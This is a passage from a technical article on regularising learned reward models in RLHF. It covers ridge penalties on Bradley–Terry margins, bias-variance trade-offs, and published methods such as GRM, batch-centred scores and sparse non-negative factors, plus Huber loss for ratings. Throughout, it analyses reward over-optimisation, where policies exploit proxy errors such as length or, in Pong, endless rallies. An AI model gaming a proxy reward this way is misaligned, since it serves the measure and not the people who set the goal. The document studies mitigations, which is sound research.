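The sign of an error matters too, although squared error does not depend on it. Suppose the last response instead had a gold reward of 5 and a proxy reward of −5. The mean squared error would again be 0.1, but the optimised policy would almost never produce that response, and the expected gold reward would drop from 0.005 to about zero.

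## Tikhonov regularisation of a learned reward

Tikhonov regularisation minimises the data-fitting loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the solution. Statisticians call this ridge regression when the fitted function is linear. With this penalty, a reward model learns a large reward difference only if the votes strongly support it.

### A finite margin from a single vote

After a single vote for A over B, no finite margin z minimises the Bradley–Terry loss −log σ(z). Adding a small quadratic penalty gives

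−log σ(z) + 0.05 · z²

The slope of this sum is zero where 1 − σ(z) = 0.1 · z, at a margin of about 1.6. The model then predicts an 84 per cent probability that the next rater will prefer A. A solution exists for any positive penalty because, as the margin grows, the left side of the equation, which comes from the vote, shrinks while the right side, which comes from the penalty, grows.

Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who beats another five times in a row. The unpenalised model predicts that this player is certain to win every future game between them. The penalty above gives a margin of 2.8 after five straight wins, or a 94 per cent chance of winning the next game. The margin still grows with more votes, to 3.4 after ten wins and 5.2 after a hundred. The penalty limits the effect of right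 and wrong votes equally, so if the only vote is a misclick, the fitted margin is −1.6.

Glickman shows that adding imaginary votes has nearly the same effect as the penalty. If an analyst adds δ votes to each side of a pair, one real vote for A gives A a (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ) chance of winning. Setting δ to 0.24 reproduces the 84 per cent, so for a single vote the penalty acts like about a quarter of an imaginary vote on each side. The two methods give different results when the evidence is one-sided. After a hundred unanimous votes, the margin reaches 6.0 with imaginary votes, because the loss they add grows only linearly at large margins.

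A penalty also determines the reward of a response that nobody has compared. In the earlier example with four responses, the votes fix the rewards of A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, up to a shared constant, and leave D's free. A very small penalty on each response's squared reward selects (1, 0, −1, 0), which puts D level with the average of the other three. The optimal policy at β = 1 then produces D 20 per cent of the time and earns an expected gold reward of 1.27, far more than the 0.11 it earned when D's learned reward happened to be 5. But D's learned reward comes entirely from the penalty, and would have been the same if its gold reward had been −50.

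### Which directions the penalty shrinks

The effect is easiest to see in linear least squares. Suppose raters report by how much one response is better than another, and the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w. Each row of a matrix X holds the differences in features between two compared responses, and y holds the reported margins. The penalised problem is to minimise

‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

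where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, gives the solution:

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Without the penalty, fitting the reward requires inverting XᵀX. If some eigenvalues of this matrix are close to zero, inverting them magnifies the noise, and if some are exactly zero, no inverse exists. Adding λI raises every eigenvalue by λ.

When the feature differences are uncorrelated across pairs, each weight has its own separate problem. Let s² be the sum of one feature's squared differences over all the pairs, and let u be the unpenalised estimate of its weight. Moving the weight from u to w raises the squared misfit by s²(w − u)², so the penalised estimate minimises s²(w − u)² + λw². The answer is

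w = u · s² / (s² + λ)

The multiplier s²/(s² + λ) is called the filter factor. It is close to 1 for a feature that varies widely between the compared responses and close to 0 for one that barely varies. When features are correlated, the same formula applies to the singular directions of X, which are combinations of features, and s is the corresponding singular value.

If s² is zero, the filter factor is zero regardless of what raters want. Suppose again that length and detail always rise together, so the data determine only the sum of their weights, and that this sum is 1. The penalty then sets the difference between the weights to zero, so each feature gets a weight of one half. A response with 5 units of length and no detail scores 2.5, though its correct score would be 5 if raters cared only about length and 0 if they cared only about detail.

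### An example with two features

Suppose raters judge 100 pairs of responses, and their reported margins contain noise with a variance of 1. The responses in each pair differ by 1 unit in detail and 0.1 in length, so s² is 100 for detail and 1 for length. The more detailed response is longer in exactly half of the pairs. Raters like detail (true weight 1) and dislike length for its own sake (true weight −0.5). The penalty is λ = 10.

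| | Detail | Length |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1 | −0.5 |
| s² | 100 | 1 |
| Filter factor | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Average estimate without penalty | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average estimate with penalty | 0.91 | −0.045 |
| Standard deviation without penalty | 0.1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation with penalty | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mean squared error without penalty | 0.01 | 1 |
| Mean squared error with penalty | 0.017 | 0.21 |
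| Chance of the wrong sign, with or without penalty | almost 0 | 31% |

The table shows the trade between bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the true weight, and variance is the scatter of the estimates around their average. With noise variance σ², they are

bias = −λw / (s² + λ)
variance = σ²s² / (s² + λ)²

The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. A larger λ always increases the size of the bias and reduces the variance. The penalty removes nearly four fifths of the error for length but increases the error for detail. The 100 informative pairs had already determined the detail weight well, so the penalty adds more squared bias than it removes variance.

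The last row of the table matters most for over-optimisation. The unpenalised length weight follows a normal distribution centred on −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so it comes out positive 31 per cent of the time. The penalised estimate is the same number multiplied by 0.09, and multiplying by a positive number cannot change a sign. The penalty makes the mistake smaller but no less likely. (With correlated features, a single weight can change sign as λ grows, but the estimate along a singular direction cannot.)

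With votes there is no such closed form, but the log loss is approximately quadratic near the unpenalised optimum, and half its curvature takes the place of s². Each vote contributes an eighth of the squared feature difference at even odds, but less than a hundredth at a margin of 4. Lopsided votes therefore determine the direction of a preference much better than its size, and the penalty has most influence over the size.

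### How far the policy moves

Suppose that detail and length are independent under the reference policy, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimal KL-penalised policy multiplies each feature's density by exp(ŵx/β), where x is the feature's value and ŵ its learned weight. This shifts each mean by ŵ/β and leaves the distribution normal with the same standard deviation. The KL divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts.

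Suppose an unlucky dataset gives unpenalised estimates of 1 for detail and +0.5 for length, with the length estimate one standard deviation above the true weight. At β = 1, the policy adds 1 unit of detail and 0.5 units of length. The gold reward rises by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the KL divergence is 0.63 nats. With the penalty, the policy adds 0.91 units of detail and only 0.045 of length. The gold reward rises by 0.89 at a KL divergence of 0.41 nats. At the unpenalised policy's KL divergence of 0.63 nats, the penalised policy's gold reward rises by 1.09.

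The penalty lowers the gain when the length estimate happens to be accurate. If the estimate is exactly −0.5, the gain at 0.63 nats is 1.25 without the penalty and 1.14 with it. Averaged over the noise in that estimate, the gain is about 1.01 without the penalty and 1.14 with it. Setting the length weight to zero would give 1.12, so most of the average improvement comes from nearly ignoring a feature that the data barely constrain.

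The Tikhonov penalty does not prevent over-optimisation if optimisation continues. Suppose a response cannot contain more than 3 units of detail. The gold reward is then at most 3 minus half the length, and it falls below its starting value once the average length passes 6 units. In the unlucky dataset, the policy reaches that point at β = 0.083 with the unpenalised reward and at β = 0.0076 with the penalised reward. If movement is not penalised at all (β = 0), the policy goes past that point in both cases, because only the sign of the weight then matters. The Tikhonov penalty makes the harmful shift eleven times smaller at any given β, but the policy still has a 31 per cent chance of shifting the wrong way.

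### Shrinking every reward equally

Part of what a penalty does is redundant once the policy has a KL penalty of its own. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number c gives the optimal policy

π₀(y|x) · exp(c · r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Multiplying the reward by a constant c between 0 and 1 gives the same policy as keeping the original reward and replacing β with β/c. Best-of-n does not change, because it uses only the order of the scores. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty stopped their policies sooner but did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Uniform shrinkage is equivalent to a stronger penalty, so it can achieve no more than that.

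Only uneven shrinkage changes the direction in which the policy moves. In the example, the factors of 0.91 for detail and 0.09 for length amount to scaling both features by 0.91, then scaling length by a further 0.1. The first step has the same effect as raising β by 10 per cent, so the useful part is the second, which reduces length tenfold relative to detail. If both features had the same s², the penalty would shrink them equally, and a developer could get the same result by adjusting β.

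When λ is already large, raising it further mostly shrinks the weights together. The ratio of the filter factor for length to the one for detail is (100 + λ)/(100 + 100λ). It falls from 1 at λ = 0 to 0.1 at λ = 10 but never drops below 0.01, the ratio of the two values of s². Raising λ from 100 to 1,000 divides the weight on detail by 5.5 but only lowers the ratio of the filter factors from 0.020 to 0.011.

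In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), raters grade how much better one response is than another, and training learns the thresholds between the grades along with the reward. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the fitted rewards and thresholds place every training pair in its correct grade, multiplying both by any number above 1 lowers the loss. Training then has no finite optimum, so they add a squared penalty on the thresholds. This penalty does not bound the gap between the two responses' rewards for every pair, because widening the gap for a pair with the strongest grade still lowers its loss when the thresholds stay fixed.

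On a public benchmark, their method reduced the average margin of the wrongly ordered pairs from 3.83 to 0.50 compared with a standard Bradley–Terry model. They argue that this matters for reinforcement learning, where confident mistakes can mislead the policy. But shrinking the reward's scale reduces the margins of right and wrong pairs alike, and a lower β would then let the policy move as far as before. The smaller average margin alone is therefore weak evidence that the reward is safer. Rescaling cannot explain why the number of wrongly ordered pairs also fell, from 433 to 282.

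### The penalty as a prior belief

The quadratic penalty has a second reading. Suppose that before seeing any data, an analyst believes that each weight comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of τ², and that the noise is normal with variance σ². Hastie notes that the ridge estimate with

λ = σ² / τ²

is then the posterior mean, the average weight given both the belief and the data. In the example, λ = 10 expresses a belief that weights have a standard deviation of 0.32. The true weight of detail lies three standard deviations out, so this penalty is too strong for it.

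Minimising the mean squared error of one weight gives λ = σ²/w², which is 1 for detail and 4 for length and does not depend on s². *Learning the optimal Tikhonov regularizer for inverse problems* (Alberti, De Vito and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for linear problems. If the loss accounts correctly for the noise, the best quadratic penalty depends only on the mean and covariance of the unknown, not on how the data were measured. The paper's method can estimate both quantities from a collection of known solutions, but reward learning has no collection of true human rewards to estimate them from.

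Another option is to estimate the prior from the comparisons themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. Varin and Firth (2024) do this for a model closely related to Bradley–Terry in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*.

If the prior and the noise model are correct, the ridge reward is a posterior mean, like the proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proof, so maximising it harder cannot lower the expected gold reward. This guarantee holds on average over the rewards the prior allows, so there can still be a 31 per cent chance of going the wrong way on one particular reward. It also requires the linear model to hold for every response the policy produces. In the example, raters compared responses that differed in length by a tenth of a unit, and their answers don't show that the same weight applies to a response 6 units longer.

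For votes, the match is looser because the penalised log loss picks the most probable reward, which need not equal the posterior mean. For example, a penalty of 0.05z² on the margin z corresponds to a prior variance of 10. After a single vote, the most probable margin is 1.6, but the posterior mean is 2.2.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The usual way to choose λ is cross-validation. The analyst splits the comparisons into K parts, fits the model to all but one, and measures the unpenalised loss on the part left out. After repeating this for every part and several values of λ, the analyst keeps the value with the lowest total loss. Glickman warns that very small datasets may not contain enough information to determine λ, and he recommends looking at the whole curve of loss against λ as well as its lowest point.

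The two-feature example shows how flat that curve can be. For pairs like those in the data, the mean squared error of the predicted margin falls from 0.020 without a penalty to a minimum of 0.012 near λ = 2.3. Held-out labels also contain noise with variance 1, so the cross-validation error falls only from 1.020 to 1.012. Over the same range, the mean squared error of the length weight falls from 1 to 0.21. This improvement barely affects the held-out score because the held-out pairs hardly differ in length. It matters more for an optimised policy, which can change length freely.

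Glickman advises matching the parts to the prediction task. To predict the results of new players, for example, an analyst would hold out every game of selected players. A reward-model developer could likewise hold out whole kinds of response, such as all the longest ones. That is a harder test than holding out random pairs, but no split of the existing data can test the model on responses longer than any that raters have compared.

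The discrepancy principle, as *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) describes it, instead sets λ so that the remaining misfit equals the noise level multiplied by a number slightly above 1. A closer fit would fit the noise. In the example, the noise in 100 reports has a typical total size of 10, so a multiplier of 1.05 allows a misfit of 10.5. This gives a λ of about 50, roughly twenty times the best value for prediction, and filter factors of 0.67 for detail and 0.02 for length.

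This principle requires an estimate of the noise level, as *Optimal Regularization Parameters for General-Form Tikhonov Regularization* (2014) points out. For preference data, the corresponding quantity would be the raters' error rate, which is hard to estimate, as Pan and colleagues' widely varying figures showed. Generalised cross-validation needs no such estimate, but *Accelerated Alternating Minimization for X-ray Tomographic Reconstruction* (2021) cites several studies in which it occasionally chose far too small a penalty.

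Most software for neural networks minimises the average loss per pair. Jalnapurkar (2014), in *Learning a regression function via Tikhonov regularization*, explains that the best penalty shrinks as data accumulate. If a developer instead keeps the penalty on the average loss fixed, its effective strength λ grows in proportion to the number of pairs, as s² does. The filter factor for length would then stay at 0.09 even with 10,000 pairs of the same kind, although that many would determine the weight fairly well. With λ held at 10, the factor would rise to 0.91.

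### Early practice

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined several of these tools in one of the first systems to train deep networks on human comparisons. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and chose the better clip. A neural network learned a reward from about 700 choices for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, while a second network learned to maximise that reward.

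Christiano and colleagues put a squared penalty on the reward network's weights. For each reward network, they held out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37 per cent, and adjusted the penalty during training to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio is a sign of overfitting and means the penalty should be stronger. The rule requires no estimate of the noise, but it controls the ratio of the two losses and doesn't minimise the validation loss.

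"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" handles mistaken answers separately from the penalty, by assuming that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time. The predicted chance of preferring A becomes 0.05 + 0.9 · σ(m), where the margin m is A's predicted reward minus B's, so it stays between 5 and 95 per cent. This assumption widens margins, whereas the penalty narrows them. A vote of nine to one implies a margin of 2.8 under the assumption and 2.2 without it. The penalty is still needed, because the loss from a single vote keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin is.

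Before training the policy, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the games. They note that the scale is arbitrary and that changing the learning rate and the entropy bonus would have had the same effect. The entropy bonus rewards varied behaviour and plays a role similar to β. Rescaling cancelled any uniform shrinkage, so the penalty could affect the policy only by shrinking the reward unevenly.

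Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. A program that knew the true score supplied all the labels in these tests, so none were wrong. One variant dropped the squared penalty and kept only dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They report its results only as learning curves, without discussing them. They single out a variant that kept the penalty but used only comparisons collected at the start of training. Its reward network captured only part of the true reward, and maximising the learned reward sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to keep judging new behaviour while the policy trains.

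## Penalties used in large reward models

In a linear reward, each weight is the effect of one feature, so a penalty on the weights shrinks the effects for which the votes give little evidence. The individual weights of a neural network don't correspond to effects in this way. For example, suppose a small network scores a response of length x by v · max(0, u · x). Setting (u, v) to (1, 1) or (10, 0.1) gives every response the same reward, but the sum of squared weights is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second. For a given slope c = u · v, the smallest possible sum is 2|c|, so a quadratic penalty on these weights amounts to a penalty proportional to the absolute value of the slope.

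Weight decay, the usual form of this penalty in large networks, also pulls every weight towards zero. A large reward model starts from a pretrained language model, and setting its weights to zero would erase everything it had learned about language.

Penalising only the final layer, which turns the hidden state (the network's internal representation of the text) into a score, would have little effect. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write the score as

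r = ‖W‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

where W holds the final layer's weights, h is the hidden state and ψ is the angle between them. After training with the Bradley–Terry loss, ‖W‖ was still close to its starting value of about 1. The distance between the hidden states of the two responses in a pair had grown steadily, and its spread had grown too. The margins had widened through the hidden states, which a penalty on W does not touch.

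Researchers have therefore penalised other things. These penalties can improve accuracy on unseen pairs, delay the point where the gold reward starts to fall, or raise its peak. A delay alone may not help. In the earlier example of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, the gold reward peaked at 1.25, at a distance of 2.5. With constants a = 0.5 and b = 0.05 instead, the peak is still 1.25 but occurs at a distance of 5, so the policy has to move further for the same gain.

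### Preserving what the language model knows

The final layer of a new reward model starts with random weights. Early in training, gradients that pass through this random layer can distort the features that the language model learned from far more text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, counter this with a method called GRM. They keep the language model's original output layer next to the new reward layer and train both on the same hidden states:

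loss = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text
L_text = −log σ(b · log π(y|x))

Here L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss, y is the preferred response, and π(y|x) is the probability that the original output layer gives it. The default settings are α = 0.01 and b = 0.1. For any long response, π(y|x) is tiny, so L_text is almost exactly −b · log π(y|x), which is 0.1 times the ordinary loss for predicting text. Training therefore pushes the hidden states to stay useful for writing text while they become useful for scoring it.

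The table shows the percentage of pairs that each reward model ordered correctly. The reward models are built on the first-generation Gemma language model with 2 billion parameters. The Unified-Feedback test pairs resemble the training data, unlike those from HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, a set of human judgements on chatbot answers.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
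|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen language model | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Plain Bradley–Terry | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen language model | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Plain Bradley–Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen language model | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Plain Bradley–Terry | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
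| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, training the whole network gave higher accuracy on familiar data than freezing the language model, but lower accuracy on HHH-Alignment, as the distortion hypothesis predicts. GRM did better than both methods. With 40,000 pairs, GRM also beat an average of three separately trained reward models, which scored 72.2 on HHH-Alignment.

Yang and colleagues also applied the text loss to general pretraining text instead of the preferred responses. With 40,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 74.5 per cent, halfway between the plain model and GRM. Preserving general language ability may therefore explain about half of the gain in that case, and the rest seems to depend on text that resembles the preference data.

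The theory behind GRM promises more than the method delivers. It starts from a reward model trained against the policy that will exploit it:

minimise L_reward + γ · max over π of {E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)}

The maximum equals β · log Z, where Z is the constant from the optimal-policy formula. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have learned rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1. Raising D's reward from 0 to 5 increases log Z from 1.11 to 3.69, so minimising this objective would push D's reward down even though nobody has compared D with another response.

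Computing Z requires a sum over possible responses, which Yang and colleagues considered too computationally demanding, so they replaced the policy implied by the reward with the separate text output. The text loss contains no rewards, so it can change D's reward only through the shared hidden states. They also tested a simpler penalty that directly raises the rewards of preferred responses. With 40,000 pairs, the model trained with this penalty scored 70.0 per cent on HHH-Alignment, no better than the plain model, but the penalty left out Z, the term that would have lowered D's reward.

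### GRM under optimisation

To test over-optimisation, Yang and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The policy was the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For best-of-n, they drew up to 405 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of up to 5 nats. They also trained the policy with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, for one pass through the data with no KL penalty.

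With proxies built on Mistral 7B, the gold reward under best-of-n reached about 1.5 with GRM and only 0.5 with the plain loss. The plain model's gold reward levelled off or fell beyond about 4 nats, while GRM's was still rising at 5. Under PPO, the baselines' gold rewards began to fall early in training, while GRM's kept rising. If GRM's gold reward does eventually fall, it does so beyond the range tested. That range was modest for best-of-n, which Gao and colleagues continued to about 10 nats.

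The gold model was a Mistral 7B model trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset, so it may share errors with the Mistral proxies. A second check used GPT-4o as the judge on 100 prompts. The policy trained with GRM beat the one trained with the plain reward model in 68 per cent of cases with Gemma proxies and 73 per cent with Mistral proxies, and lost in 27 and 21 per cent respectively.

Yang and colleagues then flipped a quarter of the 20,000 labels. Most of the proxies over-optimised more severely, but GRM's gold reward still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards. The text loss probably helps, even though it doesn't detect or correct flipped labels, because a flip changes it very little. When a label is flipped, the loss raises the probability of the worse response, but that response is usually fluent text too.

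Accuracy predicted these results poorly. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, raised the accuracy of a Mistral model trained on 40,000 pairs from 68.2 to 72.1 per cent on the RewardBench benchmark. But when Yang and colleagues optimised against Mistral proxies trained with label smoothing, the gold reward fell rapidly and ended below that of the other baselines.

For robot control, *REBEL* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) adds a term for the learning agent's own preferences to the loss that fits the reward to human comparisons. The paper reports up to 70 per cent better sample efficiency than earlier methods, meaning that the agent needed fewer samples to reach a similar return. Faster learning does not by itself show that the added term prevents a later fall in the true return.

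### Centring the scores in each batch

Hong and colleagues attribute over-optimisation mainly to the spread of hidden-state sizes. On their account, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps widening margins by enlarging some hidden states, and the reward model then gives extreme scores to unfamiliar text. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds the squared average of all the rewards in a training batch:

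loss = L_reward + λ · [(1/2B) · Σ (r(preferred) + r(rejected))]²

where B is the number of pairs in the batch and the sum runs over those pairs. Hong and colleagues argue that this penalises outliers, and they give a gradient proportional to each response's own reward. Differentiating the formula gives a different result. The gradient with respect to every reward in the batch is the same, the batch average divided by B. A batch containing rewards of +100 and −100 has an average of zero and incurs no penalty, while a batch in which every reward is 1 does incur one.

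The penalty also has no direct effect on margins. Raising the preferred response's reward and lowering the other's by the same amount leaves their sum unchanged. A single unanimous vote can therefore still push the margin towards infinity. A Tikhonov penalty would prevent this.

What the penalty does constrain is the average reward of each pair. If μ is the mean of these pair averages over the dataset and V is their variance, the expected penalty over random batches is

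λ · (μ² + V/B)

With a batch size of 128, the penalty keeps the overall average reward near zero but only weakly limits how much the pair averages vary between prompts. The votes don't determine either quantity, but neither affects a policy trained prompt by prompt.

Hong and colleagues measured a much smaller spread of hidden-state sizes with the penalty, including on unfamiliar prompts and responses. Since the penalty does not act on margins directly, the effect must come through the parameters that all responses share. A network whose scores drift upwards together may need larger hidden states to produce them, but no experiment has isolated this mechanism.

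### Accuracy and gold reward with centred scores

For their main accuracy test, Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold standard to label 51,200 pairs of responses from 17 language models, without adding noise to the labels. They trained reward models from the Llama and Qwen families with λ = 0.001 and tested them on new prompts answered by four other language models. They measured accuracy with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

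Across the four base models with published figures, τ rose by 0.001 to 0.024. For Llama 3B it rose from 0.609 to 0.631, so the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 80.5 to 81.5 per cent. Accuracy on familiar prompts and response types changed by less than half a point. Hong and colleagues use "over-optimisation" to mean that accuracy rises on familiar data but stalls or falls on unfamiliar data. This is a form of overfitting and can happen without a policy.

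Results from two other losses give mixed support to the hidden-state explanation. A loss that pushes rewards further apart did worse than the plain loss on every base model and test, as expected. But a loss that divides each margin by the size of the two rewards, so that a larger scale no longer lowers the loss, did worst of all. Hong and colleagues conclude that size carries useful information and needs only gentle control. The second loss also limits the predicted probability of any preference to 80 per cent, which could alone explain its poor results.

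They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against 3-billion-parameter reward models using RLOO, which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. With two responses per prompt, as here, only the difference between their rewards matters, so the penalty could help only by changing those differences. The gold reward stalled in the second half of training with the plain loss, but kept rising with the batch penalty and ended higher. It had not started to fall when training ended, so its peak is unknown.

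A larger test used Llama 8B and 80,000 high-quality comparisons. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark where the rejected response in each hard pair is longer and better formatted than the preferred one.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
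| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

A stronger penalty improved accuracy on the hard pairs by 7.9 points and reduced it on the easy ones by 6.5, with no overall gain. This is consistent with the model giving less weight to length and formatting, which mislead it on hard pairs and help it on easy ones. The stronger penalty may still be worthwhile, because RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs predicts the quality of the resulting policy and accuracy on easy pairs does not. The row for λ = 0 comes from a published model that Hong and colleagues did not train, so the trend across the other three rows is more reliable evidence.

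The policy trained with λ = 0.001 wrote answers 39 per cent shorter than the policy trained with the published model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for length, was 9.0 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for the other policy. The "7% increase" in the paper's abstract is this 0.6-point difference as a proportion of 8.4.

### Sparse, non-negative factors

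Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the form of the reward as well as adding a penalty. The score becomes a sum over 1,024 factors:

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

Each θ measures how strongly a factor is present in this response, and each Φ is the weight of that factor for all responses. None of them can be negative. The network outputs a probability distribution for each θ, training learns another for each Φ, and the loss is

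L_reward + η · (KL_θ + KL_Φ)

The two KL terms measure how far these distributions are from a prior, and are unrelated to the KL divergence between policies. The prior density for a factor of size z is e^(−z), and its negative logarithm is z, so the penalty would be linear if training picked the single most probable value. A linear penalty can set a weak factor exactly to zero, whereas a quadratic one only shrinks it.

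Duan and colleagues expect the θs to separate real quality from superficial cues such as length, and the Φs of superficial factors to shrink towards zero. However, the prior does not distinguish between the two kinds of factor. If longer answers usually win in the training data, a length factor helps to predict the votes, and the penalty does not single it out for removal.

With 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs and the first-generation Gemma model, the method raised accuracy from 70.3 to 83.6 per cent on HHH-Alignment and from 64.5 to 72.5 per cent on RewardBench. With only 1,000 pairs, it matched the RewardBench accuracy that the plain loss reached with 20,000.

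The penalty itself may account for little of the improvement over the plain loss. Duan and colleagues found that η = 0.00001 worked best on average across four test sets. But at a tenth of that strength, the worst setting they tried, accuracy on RewardBench was still 72.7 per cent, slightly above the main result. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the new output layers, the ban on negative values or the random sampling during training.

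The method also beat the plain loss on RewardBench when a quarter of the labels were flipped. Flipping the labels reduced its advantage from 8.0 to 6.5 points with the first-generation Gemma model but increased it from 4.0 to 13.1 points with the second-generation model. These mixed results are only weak evidence that the method helps with flipped labels in particular.

On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the correlation between a response's length and its reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. The rejected response in these pairs is longer by design, so any method that ranks more pairs correctly tends to lower the correlation. This drop confirms that the reward depends less on length in these pairs, but it is not independent of the accuracy gain.

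### Policies trained on the sparse reward

The evidence on optimisation is more limited. Duan and colleagues report that in best-of-n tests their model's choices stayed aligned with the gold reward as the KL divergence grew, while the plain model's choices moved away from it. They also used reinforcement learning with PPO to train two Llama-based policies, which they tested on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding.

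Reported average accuracy rose from 62.83 to 74.98 per cent for one policy and from 55.68 to 62.25 for the other. But the individual starting scores in the same table average 67.5 and 62.1, which reduces the gains to 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two thirds of the larger gain comes from a single trivia test, where accuracy rose from 33 to 72 per cent. For the second policy, four of the five rival methods have higher averages when the averages are calculated from individual scores.

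Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers. On average, they preferred the trained policy's answer in 51 per cent of cases and the original Llama model's in 31 per cent. This shows that training improved the policy, but not that the new reward model was responsible, because the comparison did not include a policy trained against a plain reward model.

### Comparisons with weight decay and tests by other groups

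Hong et al., Yang et al. and Duan et al. do not list tuned weight decay among their baselines. Yang et al. used AdamW, an optimiser with built-in weight decay, but do not list the decay strength in their settings. This evidence therefore leaves open whether any of the three methods beats a well-chosen weight penalty.

The nearest comparison is between the frozen and fully trained models in the GRM table. Freezing the language model is equivalent to an infinite penalty on moving its weights from their pretrained values, and ordinary training to no penalty. With 8,000 pairs, the frozen model did better on HHH-Alignment and the fully trained model did better on Unified-Feedback, so an intermediate penalty might have beaten both.

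Such a test would have been easy to run. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Weight decay on that correction would pull the model back towards the pretrained weights, which avoids the drawback of shrinking all the weights towards zero.

Duan and colleagues independently tested GRM on the second-generation Gemma model, which the original paper did not use. With 40,000 pairs, GRM raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 84.2 to 85.5 per cent. This gain of 1.3 points was smaller than the 8.4 points on the older model because the stronger starting model left much less room for improvement. On RM-Bench, where they used the older model, GRM scored 57.1 per cent, compared with 57.3 for the plain loss. These tests measured only accuracy, not GRM's effect on the gold reward.

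No experiment has compared all three methods. Hong and colleagues did not include GRM among their baselines. Duan and colleagues did not include the batch penalty, but they did combine GRM's text loss with their own factors. With 40,000 pairs and the older Gemma model, this combination scored 82.4 per cent on HHH-Alignment and 71.8 on RewardBench, slightly below the 83.6 and 72.5 for the factors alone.

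## Huber loss for ratings and for comparisons

A robust loss limits how strongly any single label can influence the fit, whereas penalties on weights, hidden states or factors constrain the whole reward function. The best-known example is the Huber loss, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964 for numerical data. It suits ratings well but adds less for comparisons, because the usual log loss already limits the influence of a wrong label.

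### Five ratings, one of them absurd

Suppose five people rate the same response out of ten. Four give 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the fifth means to give 7 but types 70. Minimising the squared error gives the mean, 19.6.

The Huber loss of a residual t, the rating minus the fitted value, is

t²/2 if |t| ≤ λ
λ|t| − λ²/2 if |t| > λ

where λ is now a threshold. The slope of the loss measures how hard a rating pulls on the fitted value. It equals t for small residuals and never exceeds λ in size. With λ = 1, the 70 pulls up with a force of 1 and the 6 pulls down with a force of 1. These two cancel, so the estimate is the mean of the other three ratings, 7.33. If the fifth rater had typed 700, the mean would have been 145.6 and the Huber estimate would still have been 7.33.

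A very large threshold λ gives the mean of the ratings and a very small one gives the median, so λ should match the size of ordinary disagreement between raters. The estimate for a single response stays reasonable as long as absurd ratings are a minority.

### A free correction for each rating

The Huber loss is the same as squared loss with an adjustable correction δ for each rating, where each correction costs λ times its absolute value:

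minimise over δ: (t − δ)²/2 + λ|δ|

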